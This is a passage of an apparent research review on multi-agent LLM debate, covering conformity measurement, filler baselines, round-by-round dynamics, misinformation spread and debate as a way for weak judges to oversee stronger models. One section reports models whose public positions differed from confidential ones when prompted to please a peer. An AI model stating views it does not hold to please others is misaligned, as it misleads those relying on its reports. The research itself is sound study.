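Hao and colleagues repeated their experiment with two newer models. Without seeing peers' answers, DeepSeek V4 Flash changed 11.91% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.83% after seeing peers' answers, so subtracting the baseline would give a conformity of about -26 points. The researchers suggest that Qwen3-Plus is very unstable when prompted to reconsider, and that seeing peers' answers makes it more stable.

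The next table compares two conformity rates calculated from the published counts. Both use the number of cases in which an agent that was stable alone adopted a peer's answer. One rate divides that number by the number of stable pairs, and the other divides it by the total number of pairs.

| Model | Changed with no peers | Adopted, share of stable pairs | Adopted, share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
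| GPT-4o | 36.98% | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.91% | 21.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 74.07% | 38.7% | 10.0% |

The order of the models reverses completely depending on whether the rate covers only stable pairs or all pairs. Qwen3-Plus looks the most conformist on stable pairs alone, because few of its pairs are stable and many of those change. It looks the least conformist across all pairs, because most of its changes would have happened anyway. The ranking is also uncertain because each model was tested on the questions its own copies disagreed on, and these differed between models. DeepSeek's five copies disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions.

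A conformity figure is therefore hard to interpret without the no-peer rate and the denominator. The results also vary with the experiment's settings. On the graduate-level science questions, raising GPT-4o's temperature (the setting that controls randomness) from 0 to 1 increased its no-peer rate from 39% to 47%, while strict conformity stayed between 26% and 29%. With three to eleven agents, strict conformity varied between 21% and 33% without a clear trend.

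### Replacing the peers' messages with other text

A no-peer prompt is also shorter than one with peers' messages, and a longer prompt can change an answer whatever the extra text is about. Some researchers therefore replace the messages with filler. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* measured several such baselines on six small open models. Each model answered a question, read some added text and answered again. The table shows how often it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

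| Added text | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question carefully | 19.7% |
| An answer option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| The same wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The expert panel added just 12.9 points to the effect of the bare wrong answer, and the numbered people reduced that effect. A benchmark that reported only the last row would therefore seem to show far more deference to experts than there was. Developers of agent systems have little need to separate the effect of an answer from that of its speaker, since a peer's message normally comes with both. The six neutral reminders are a better baseline for them, and the models still scored 38 points lower with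 the numbered people than with those reminders.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) used a different filler, reasoning about unrelated problems. Groups of ten copies of a small model answered hard mathematics problems (GSM-Hard) and multiple-choice questions about science, logic and accounting (MMLU-Hard), then had two rounds to revise their answers. Depending on the condition, the agents read their peers' reasoning, the filler, or only their own earlier answer. The table shows how often the group's final vote was right.

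| Test and model | Peers' reasoning | Unrelated reasoning | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

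Peers' reasoning never gave the best result, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. But on the mathematics problems, an average of 83.5% of the Qwen agents ended up agreeing on one answer when they read their peers' reasoning, compared with 71.4% when they read unrelated reasoning. The peers' messages increased agreement without improving accuracy, and they took 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone.

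Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated reasoning may still affect an agent's answer, because a clear solution to another problem could teach it a useful method. Ministral's collapse on mathematics may be partly due to a limit of 350 tokens per reply. On MMLU-Hard, the researchers found that this limit often cut the model off before it stated an answer. They raised the limit there but kept it for GSM-Hard.

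The effect of filler also varies between models. Hao and colleagues chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, told each model that it had earlier given the right answer, and showed it a wrong one from a single peer. When the peer only asserted that its answer was correct, GPT-4o adopted it 64.8% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash 23.8%. Adding two paragraphs of filler, which praised the answer without addressing the question, raised GPT-4o's rate to 78.2% but lowered DeepSeek's to 11.8%. Both models adopted the wrong answer most often when the peer gave a plausible false argument about the question (87.0% and 37.2%). The versions differed in length, so content may not explain the whole difference. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing false passages with relevant truths, irrelevant truths and filler, all of similar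 length.

### What agents say and what they hold

The replies agents write in a debate can make their answers seem to change far more than they do. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* recorded both replies and answers for committees discussing 50 opinion questions from international surveys. In each turn, a member wrote a reply, rated how far it agreed with the message it was replying to, and stated its current answer to the survey question. The other members saw only the reply. Some prompts told the member to be friendly and look for common ground, and others told it to be hostile and test the other position.

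The tone of the instructions had a large effect on what members said. Depending on the committee, they reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. But in debates between two members, they changed their own answer in only 4% to 5% of turns. The experimenter also secretly told some members to oppose whatever they had just read. The share of recipients who leaned towards disagreement in their next reply rose from 26% to 76%, but the share who changed their answer rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%.

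These low rates do not show that the models are hard to influence, because members often had no different answer to adopt. Even without a tone instruction, they strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they read. The published breakdown implies that after a peer disagreed with them, members changed their answer in roughly 11% to 23% of turns. It is unknown how many of those changes would have happened anyway, because members never answered again without a peer's message.

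An argument can also weaken a model's position without changing its answer. The open model Qwen3.8-27B rated its own earlier statement from 1 to 7 after reading either a peer's argument or filler of about the same length. In exchanges where both sides kept disagreeing, its average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the argument, a difference that a count of changed answers would not show. Inkling, another open model, gave nearly the same ratings in both cases.

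The reasons an agent writes for changing its answer can also be misleading. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among the agents that would go on to change their answer, 65.4% of those running on Qwen3.5-9B already gave the new one, compared with 22.3% when they reconsidered alone. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma 4 E4B. In many of these cases, the agent wrote its argument after making the choice the argument seemed to explain. These early choices were not firmly settled, though. When the researchers inserted Qwen's reasoning about an unrelated question before the forced answer, the gap between debate and reconsidering alone shrank from 43 points to less than 5.

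What an agent states may also depend on who will read it. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model discuss a promotion, the endorsement of a bill or the submission of a manuscript. In every round, each agent stated its position both publicly and in a confidential note that the other agent would never see. The researchers ran 750 discussions with ten models. One agent's public and confidential positions differed in 2.8% of cases when the prompt described only the two roles, and in 39.9% when the prompt also gave a reason to please the other agent, such as a past favour or a future grant.

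When the prompt included a past favour or similar history, the model's public and confidential positions differed in 9.3% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6, 60.0% for GPT-5.4 and 92.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues warn against treating the confidential note as the model's true belief, since it is another output written for a different audience. A further control would be to ask for the public position twice, because a model under conflicting pressures may just be less consistent. Even so, an experiment that records only public statements could count an agent as persuaded when it would give its old answer in private.

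### What a static conformity test can predict

A static conformity test measures how often one model abandons its own answer after seeing the answers of invented peers. Hao and colleagues' second round was similar, since the peers' answers were fixed and nobody replied. Such a test can predict an agent's first response in a real exchange if it uses the same questions, the agent's own earlier answer and a realistic mix of peers' answers, and if it measures how often the agent adopts an answer at each level of peer support. This does not extend to later rounds, because the agents then read answers they have influenced themselves.

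Most tests use invented majorities on a general set of questions, and the rates they find can be far from those among agents that exchange answers. In one such test, Hao and colleagues took 14,055 cases in which GPT-4o had been right and told it that three anonymous agents had chosen the same wrong answer and a fourth had chosen the right one. It gave up its answer in 5.05% of cases. In the main experiment, stable GPT-4o agents that were right and had one supporter among their four peers adopted a wrong answer 41.6% of the time after seeing only the peers' answers. The likely reason for the difference is that the main experiment included only questions on which copies of GPT-4o disagreed, while the larger set also contained many easy ones. Agents can adopt a different answer from a peer only when they disagree, which happens mostly on questions they find hard.

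You also can't tell from a conformity rate whether a group will become more accurate, because that depends on how often the peers are right. In a test on 250 questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, its accuracy on the second attempt was 5.6% when none of four peers had the right answer, 14.0% when one did, 61.2% when two did and 89.2% when three did. If a test presents only wrong answers from peers, it measures the harm from conformity but not the benefit.

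Making agents more independent can prevent corrections as well as harmful adoptions. Hao and colleagues told agents to change their answer only if they could give a concrete reason why it was wrong. Among the fifth of agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer, this reduced harmful adoptions by 1.4 percentage points and corrections by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. The instruction would have looked successful in a static test that showed agents only wrong answers, because such a test can't measure lost corrections.

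## Whether an effect seen in one exchange holds over many rounds

When agents go on exchanging messages for several rounds, an effect that researchers measured in one exchange may grow, fade or level off.

Suppose that a source label lowers agents' acceptance of a statement by 10 points in the first round. A simple rule for the effect E in later rounds is

E(next round) = r × E(this round) + a,

where r is the share of the effect that passes on to the next round, and a is what each round adds afresh, for example because the software repeats the label in every prompt. The table shows the effect in points for three choices of r and a.

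| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows (r = 1.3, a = 0) | 10 | 13 | 16.9 | 22.0 | 28.6 |
| Fades (r = 0.5, a = 0) | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Levels off (r = 0.5, a = 10) | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 |

One effect levels off as it approaches 20 points, while the other keeps growing until it reaches the end of the scale. After two rounds, the growing effect is still the smaller one. Many debates last only two or three rounds, which is too short to tell the two effects apart.

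### Debate as a fair game

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, model debate as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game behaves this way. The agents in the model work as follows:

1. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight.
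2. All agents answer at the same time, then read their neighbours' answers along with their own.
3. For every answer it has read, an agent adds 1 to the weight of that answer.

Let p be the right answer's share of an agent's total weight S, and let n be the number of answers the agent reads. If the neighbours' average share is also p, then on average pn of those answers are right, and the expected new share is

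(pS + pn) / (S + n) = p.

If five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, p is 60%. On average, three of the five answer correctly, and adding these answers to the weights keeps the right answer's share at 60% (6 out of 10). In a single debate, the share can rise to 80% if all five are right, or fall to 40% if only one is. These changes shrink over time, because the five new answers make up half of the total weight after the first round but only a tenth after the ninth.

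If a label lowers every agent's starting share from 60% to 50% before the debate and does nothing afterwards, the model predicts that the average difference will stay at 10 points in every later round.

The majority vote of the five agents is right 68.3% of the time before the debate and 66.7% after one round, even though each agent is as accurate as before. The agents first answer independently, so the vote cancels out some of their individual errors. After one round they have all read the same five answers and tend to be right or wrong together, so the vote cancels out fewer errors.

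The result depends on two strong assumptions, that agents count answers and ignore the quality of the arguments, and that each agent's share equals the average share of the agents it reads. The second assumption holds for identical agents who all read one another, but may not hold for agents in a line or a ring, or for a mix of different models. The analysis covers only debates in which all agents answer at once.

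If agents are more easily persuaded by right answers than by wrong ones, accuracy should gradually rise over the rounds. Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents mostly favoured the right answer when both sides had equal support. Choi and colleagues tested how much such a preference could help by using the answer key to fix each agent's answer as soon as it was right. This raised the vote's accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50.0% to 68.3%. In another test, without the answer key, they let agents keep any answer that had matched the previous majority. This raised average accuracy after five rounds to 75.2% across seven sets of questions, but a vote on the agents' first answers, with no debate, was more accurate at 76.9%.

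Choi and colleagues describe the average accuracy of five copies of Qwen2.5 7B over five rounds as "essentially flat", which is true of most of the question sets. But on formal logic, accuracy fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%. With 126 questions, a fall of this size is about the largest that chance could plausibly produce.

The flat stretch also excludes the first exchange. Working alone, Qwen got 81.4% of the arithmetic questions right, but the agents averaged 54.0% in the first debate round, after reading one another's answers. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 77.4%. On the other five sets, it changed by less than two percentage points. The debate prompt differs from the solo prompt, so the peers' answers may not be the only cause. Still, the theory fits the later rounds better than the change from working alone to debating, which is what a static experiment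 would have to predict.

### Small errors about one agent, large errors about the group

Errors can also add up when researchers use measurements of single agents to predict a group round by round, because each error changes what the simulated agents read next. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) uses standard results from probability theory to show how large the total error can get.

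Call the true probabilities of every possible course of a discussion P, and the predicted ones Q. Relative entropy, here called the divergence D, measures how far Q is from P and is zero if they are the same. If the prediction draws the agents' answers separately within each round, then

D = Σ_t E[C_t + Σ_i D_(i,t)].

Here D_(i,t) is the divergence for agent i's next answer in round t. C_t measures how strongly the agents' answers in that round depend on one another once their shared history is known, and E is an average over the courses the real discussion can take. For any quantity with a range R, the gap between its true and predicted averages is at most

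R × √(D/2).

Suppose the divergence is 0.001 per agent and round, about what separates a true probability of 50% from a predicted 52.2%. With 32 agents, 8 rounds and no extra correlation (C_t = 0), D is 0.001 × 32 × 8 = 0.256. Mean opinion runs from −1 to 1, a range of 2, so the error can be as large as 2 × √0.128, or about 0.72. If the predicted split is even, the actual split could be 86 to 14. To guarantee an error of no more than 0.1, the divergence per agent and round would have to be about 50 times smaller.

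The formula gives the largest possible error, and the actual error can be smaller. If the agents ignored one another, predicting 52.2% for each instead of 50% would shift the predicted mean opinion by only about 0.045. The error comes closer to the maximum when the agents' reactions reinforce it, as they do near a tipping point in a network cascade. Better prediction of single updates lowers the maximum, but the actual error can still rise.

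Itkin found such cases in 9,455 of the group discussions that El and colleagues had published. He fitted small statistical predictors to one set of questions and tested them on 18 others, first on single updates and then on forecasts of whole group discussions, in which the predictor generated every opinion after the starting ones. Adding neighbours' opinions to the predictor improved single-update prediction in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test, and improved the group forecast in 14 of them. Adding opinions from earlier rounds improved single-update prediction in 15 of the 16 but made no clear difference to the group forecast on average.

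The table shows an extreme case that Itkin chose as an illustration after seeing the results. It covers Llama 3.1 8B on six opinion questions, with a type of network the predictors had not been fitted to. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Information the predictor used | Loss on single updates | Error in the group's mean opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own opinions | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| Also the group's mean opinion | 0.183 | 0.421 |
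| Also the neighbours' opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

Each addition to the predictor improved its predictions of single updates but worsened its forecasts of the group. A predictor that ignored all interaction forecast the group best, probably because its errors in predicting one agent could not carry over to the next.

Reversals of this kind may not be stable. In an experiment with 20 new statements, information about past opinions made group forecasts worse for Gemma and better for Qwen when the forecasts started from the opening opinions. Itkin then fixed his predictors and comparisons in advance and ran 24 more statements, and neither effect reappeared clearly. On those 24 statements, a much simpler method that did not model who influences whom did well for Qwen. Itkin used the first three live rounds to estimate the probability that an agent that agrees will still agree in the next round,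 and the probability that one that disagrees will switch. Forecasts of rounds four to six from these two probabilities had a squared error of 0.0135, compared with 0.1443 for a predictor that used the network and had been adjusted to the same three rounds.

### Agents with the same model and the same evidence

An effect is likely to level off when the agents have nothing new to tell one another. Ji (2026) tested this in *More Debate, Same Evidence* with three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat that judged whether a text supported a claim. One agent played a skeptic, another defended the claim, and the third checked it as an expert in the subject. All three read the same text, gave a verdict, read one another's arguments and gave a second verdict. Fixed rules, mostly a majority vote, combined the second verdicts.

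The second round added little. Ji used numerical representations of meaning to measure how far each second-round argument was from everything said in the first round. The median distance was 0.068, where 0 means no difference. The agents also tended to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.67 to 0.93 between the errors of the claim's defender and those of the expert on the six sets of claims. Rewriting the roles did not remove the shared errors, since the agents still got 49 of 120 test claims wrong under all eight versions of the prompts.

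Ji argues that debate mainly moves the threshold at which the agents call a claim supported. A lower threshold helps if the judge had been rejecting too many good claims and hurts if it had been accepting too many bad ones. On claims about Wikipedia articles, the debating group recognised 76.4% of the supported claims, compared with 58.4% for a single judge, and did about as well on the unsupported ones. On texts written by AI from retrieved documents, the group caught 10.7 percentage points more of the unsupported claims but missed 6.7 points more of the supported ones. Moving the threshold too far does harm, so more rounds would not keep adding to the benefit.

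The single judge in these comparisons was a different model, GPT-5 mini, so the two models may have had different thresholds before any debate. The same doubt applies to the overall results, which ranged from 8.5 points better than the single judge to 4.4 points worse. One comparison within the group avoids this problem. On another set of Wikipedia claims, accuracy was 83.6% when agents could read the earlier arguments and 78.8% when they could not, so reading earlier arguments about the same evidence helped in at least this case.

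### A false fact that only some agents have read

The effect of misleading information can fade if some of the agents don't have it. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* measured how a false passage affected a single agent and then groups of three, using three open models and questions about common sense, facts and morals. A false passage relevant to the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 points. Irrelevant passages and filler usually lowered it by no more than 6.

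In the debates, one, two or all three agents read the same false passage. No agent was deliberately deceptive, and none was told that the passage might be wrong. For comparison, the researchers took a majority vote of three separate answers from the same model, with the same number of false passages and no discussion.

When one of the three agents had been misled by reading a false passage, the group lost far less accuracy than that agent would have alone. Discussion did not produce this benefit, because debate was never significantly more accurate than a vote without discussion. On moral questions, debate was 7 to 12 points less accurate with all three models, since the misled agent sometimes persuaded the others when a vote would have overruled it. With two or three misled agents, debate improved accuracy for two of the models, by up to 24 points when the agents voted at the end. However,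 a group in which all three agents had read the false passage was still 16 to 45 points less accurate than one agent that had not read it.

The misled agent influenced the group by disagreeing more often, which gave it more chances to change another agent's answer. It was not especially persuasive when it disagreed. Between the first and second turns, agents that disagreed with it adopted its answer less often than they adopted the answer of a dissenting peer that had not read the passage. Between the second and third turns there was no difference. Over several turns the groups settled on an answer and did not drift further towards the false one, so the effect levelled off once no disagreements were left.

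A static test of the false passage would have predicted that the group would do worse, but not by how much, because that depends on how many agents have read the passage. The effect is also not proportional to the number of agents who have read a passage. In groups of three answering the common-sense questions, one misled agent caused 25% to 28% of the loss that three caused, while one agent with a relevant true passage produced 48% to 81% of the gain that three produced.

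Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the extra information might be unreliable weakened the effect further. When all three agents had read the false passage, this warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points with a vote and up to 28 when the last speaker's answer counted as the group's. When the passage was true, the warning did not measurably lower accuracy under voting. Two other models had confirmed that every false passage used in the debates was misleading. Such passages mislead more than the average false passage, so accuracy may fall less in ordinary use.

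### Trust built up from earlier answers

Over a longer collaboration, an unreliable agent's influence should also fade as the other agents notice its mistakes. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, found that small models hardly learn to discount an unreliable peer by themselves. They gave a model five earlier questions with answers from two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, followed by a new question with both peers' answers. The record did not mark which earlier answers were correct. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and Llama on such cases, rewarding right answers.

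The next test swapped the peers' roles, so that the peer with the good record was now wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. When Qwen could read the peers' reasoning on mathematics problems, its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. This small drop is not a fault in itself, because an agent that checks the reasoning should side with whichever peer is right now. But when both peers gave wrong answers, accuracy fell to 48.7%, and when Qwen saw only their answers without the reasoning, it fell to 5.4%, compared with 64.9% for the same model trained to work alone. Qwen had learned neither to use the record nor to check its peers reliably.

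Splitting the task into two steps improved accuracy even without training. The model first read only the record and wrote a short profile of each peer, then received the new question along with the profiles. When peers gave answers without reasoning, Qwen's accuracy on programming questions rose from 50.0% to 75.7%, and Llama's from 37.8% to 63.5%. The reliable peer stayed reliable in this test, so trusting it always helped.

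In the betting experiments by Bo and colleagues, the newer models followed a predictor's record almost perfectly, but they were much larger and the prompt showed the actual outcomes. A label's effect is therefore most likely to fade when agents learn who was right. If they see only one another's answers, the effect may last a long time because little contradicts the label.

### Speaking order

Whether agents answer at the same time or in turn can matter more than the number of rounds. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts from an internet forum. The models could blame the writer, the other side, both or neither, or ask for more information. They debated until they agreed or had completed four rounds.

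When two models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 became the most conformist of the three. In a statistical model that Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted to all the debates, each verdict already given in a round multiplied the odds that the next speaker would repeat it.

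| Model | Odds of repeating its own last verdict | Odds of repeating a verdict given earlier in the same round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | × 8.3 | × 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | × 4.4 | × 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | × 2.8 | × 5.2 |

GPT-4.1 tends to keep a verdict it has already given, but to adopt someone else's if it has not yet given one. A ranking of models by how easily they are swayed therefore depends on whether they see the other verdict before or after giving their own. GPT-4.1 would rank as the most easily swayed of the three in a static experiment that showed it a peer's verdict first, and as the least easily swayed in an experiment where it gave its own first.

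When models tend to conform, having them speak in turn can spread one agent's bias to the whole group. A biased agent that answers at the same time as two others affects only its own verdict, but if it speaks first and the others repeat its verdict, it affects all three. For example, when GPT-4.1 opened a three-way debate and Claude spoke last, more than 70% of the conflicts ended with the writer cleared of blame, the verdict GPT-4.1 favours. This tendency disappeared when Claude spoke second. All of the spread happens in the first round, because the debate ends as soon as everyone agrees.

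The last speaker can have an advantage too. In the misinformation experiments, other agents adopted the misled agent's answer in 24% to 62% of disagreements when the misled agent spoke last in each turn, and in 0% to 17% when it spoke first. The other agents answered again in later turns, when the last speaker's message was the most recent one they had read.

Some of the change that looks like an effect of debate happens before the models exchange any messages. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also gave each model the 1,000 conflicts alone, three times, with no mention of a debate. Gemini cleared the writer in about 27% of cases when alone, but in 51% to 52% in the first round of a simultaneous debate, when it had received the debate instructions but nothing from the other model. Claude's share rose by only about 4 points and GPT-4.1's by 3 to 9. Anyone who compared Gemini's solo verdicts with its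 final ones would attribute to the discussion a shift of about 25 points that came from the prompt.

### Losses from splitting a question over turns

Effects can also build up over turns when no other agent takes part. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on three sets of medical multiple-choice questions. They first showed each model all the options at once, then presented the same options over several turns, starting with the right answer and one wrong one. Each further turn suggested another wrong answer, and the model could keep its choice or switch. The conversation ended at the first switch.

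Every model was more accurate on the first pair of options than on the full set, because choosing between two is easier. Over the whole conversation, however, most did worse than when they saw all the options at once. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, 14 of the 17 models lost accuracy, and the average loss was 16.4 points. This happens because errors compound. If a model picks the right answer 90% of the time in the first turn and keeps it 90% of the time in each of two further turns, it still has the right answer in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of cases. If the same model scores 80% with all the options in view, it loses 7 points over the conversation despite its 90% rate in each turn.

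The loss was twice as large when the researchers removed the right answer and the model had to keep answering "none of the above". On the licensing questions, models' share of correct refusals fell by an average of 32.4 points. On difficult cases from medical journals, GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 points when defending a right answer but 29.5 when defending a refusal. When models gave up a refusal, they often switched to wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate as right ones.

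The effect is more likely to grow over rounds in this set-up because a switch is final. Agents in a debate can change back, and when Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o agents to reconsider alone, the agents made more corrections than new errors. The set-up most closely resembles a chain of agents in which each passes on one answer and none returns to an earlier choice. A debate that introduces one new proposal per round may also lose accuracy in this way, even if no agent is persuasive. If the control had no peers and a single extra turn, the whole loss would be wrongly attributed to the peers. To separate persuasion from the effect of repeated new proposals, the control would have to present the same proposals over the same number of turns.

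## Whether a good judge of single claims is a good judge of debates

Judging an adversarial debate is the role in an exchange most similar to judging a single statement, so results from single-statement experiments are most likely to carry over to it. But a debate judge has to choose between two advocates, one of whom is defending something false.

### The protocol and its baselines

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human and AI judges as follows:

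1. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair asks whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only gave up research into them.
2. The judge picks the statement that seems correct and rates its own confidence from 0 to 100.
3. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend one statement each. In each of three rounds, both write up to 100 words at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds.
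4. The judge reads the whole debate and answers again.

One baseline is the judge's answer in step 2, which shows what the judge believed without help. The other is consultancy, in which a single adviser defends an assigned statement, false about half of the time, and the judge can ask questions. If debate beats consultancy, the benefit comes from hearing two opposed sides, not just from hearing more about the subject.

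*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that human judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% of the time after hearing one human adviser.

### Human judges and AI judges

Of the 507 people in Carro and colleagues' experiments, 92 judged a debate in this way and 80 heard a single adviser. The AI judges were eight models that score below Claude Opus 4.5 on general benchmarks. The table shows how often each judge was right.

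| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 |

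Only the gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant.

People mostly changed their minds in the right direction. Of the 54 who started out wrong, 19 switched to the true statement, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched away from it. With a single adviser, 18 of 41 people switched from a right answer and 16 of 39 switched from a wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, even though average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

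With 92 people, the final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and its lead over the consultancy group's final accuracy could be due to chance. The group that judged debates had also started with unusually low accuracy. Two further groups judged a debate alone before discussing it with others. Across all three groups, which had about 320 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This is firmer evidence that debate helps people, but the gain is about 10 points instead of 16.

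An earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), supports the same conclusion. People's final judgements correlated with the facts at 0.41 after a debate and 0.20 after consultancy. However, Carro and colleagues note that AI judges with assigned personas did better than people in that experiment.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The AI judges had probably seen most of the facts in training, so the debates could teach them little and could turn many right answers into wrong ones. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic, which brought the larger models' initial accuracy to between 50% and 54%. After the debates, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%,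 while that of the other three large models hardly changed.

But a model told to believe something false differs from a person who doesn't know the answer. With a false belief in its instructions, GPT-5.2's score fell from 16.7% to 5.6% after it read the debates, although it had improved after reading them without such instructions. It may have been doing what it was told, a problem the researchers acknowledge. The paper's title is also too strong, because three of the five larger models improved significantly either with or without an assigned belief.

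The small open models instead tended to favour whichever argument came first in each round. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% of the time when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. A judge with this bias can still do well on single claims, where there is no second argument.

Presentation can also sway people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge one debate each about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an emphasis on early information. These techniques moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. The effect may be smaller in general, because the researchers kept only debates in which the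 technique had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

Their participants were right 63% of the time when the advocate for the true culprit spoke first and 41% when that advocate spoke second. There were only four stories, and the true culprit's advocate always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the difference could be due to speaking order or to two of the stories being easier.

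### Is there a capability threshold for judges?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers can all be checked by software. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it acted as critic. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The critic could agree with the proposer, because it wasn't assigned a side. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

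The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. In the table, the gain is macro-F1 with debate minus macro-F1 with consultancy, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last two columns show how often judges that reached a correct verdict had done their own checking.

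| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate | Own checks, consultancy | Own checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
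| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, the three researchers' summary for a wider audience, says that debate helped when the judge was above a "capabilities threshold". The code results fit this, since only the best of the three judges benefited. But the threshold cannot be the ability to solve the problems, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the logic puzzles and still gained 14 points from debate.

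According to the paper, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In one successful case, the proposer's program had to build a tree whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The critic pointed out that the program would accept a total of 3 for a tree with three nodes, although the smallest possible total is 5. The judge worked through this example and rejected the program.

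In one failed case, the critic correctly warned that a program gave the wrong result for an input of zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the warning by describing a special rule for zero that the program did not contain.

The effects of the two conditions can't be separated with only five pairings, because both conditions held in the three pairings that gained and neither held in the other two. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt cut the gain for Qwen3.5-35B from 14.0 to 7.3 points, mainly because it improved the judge's performance without a critic.

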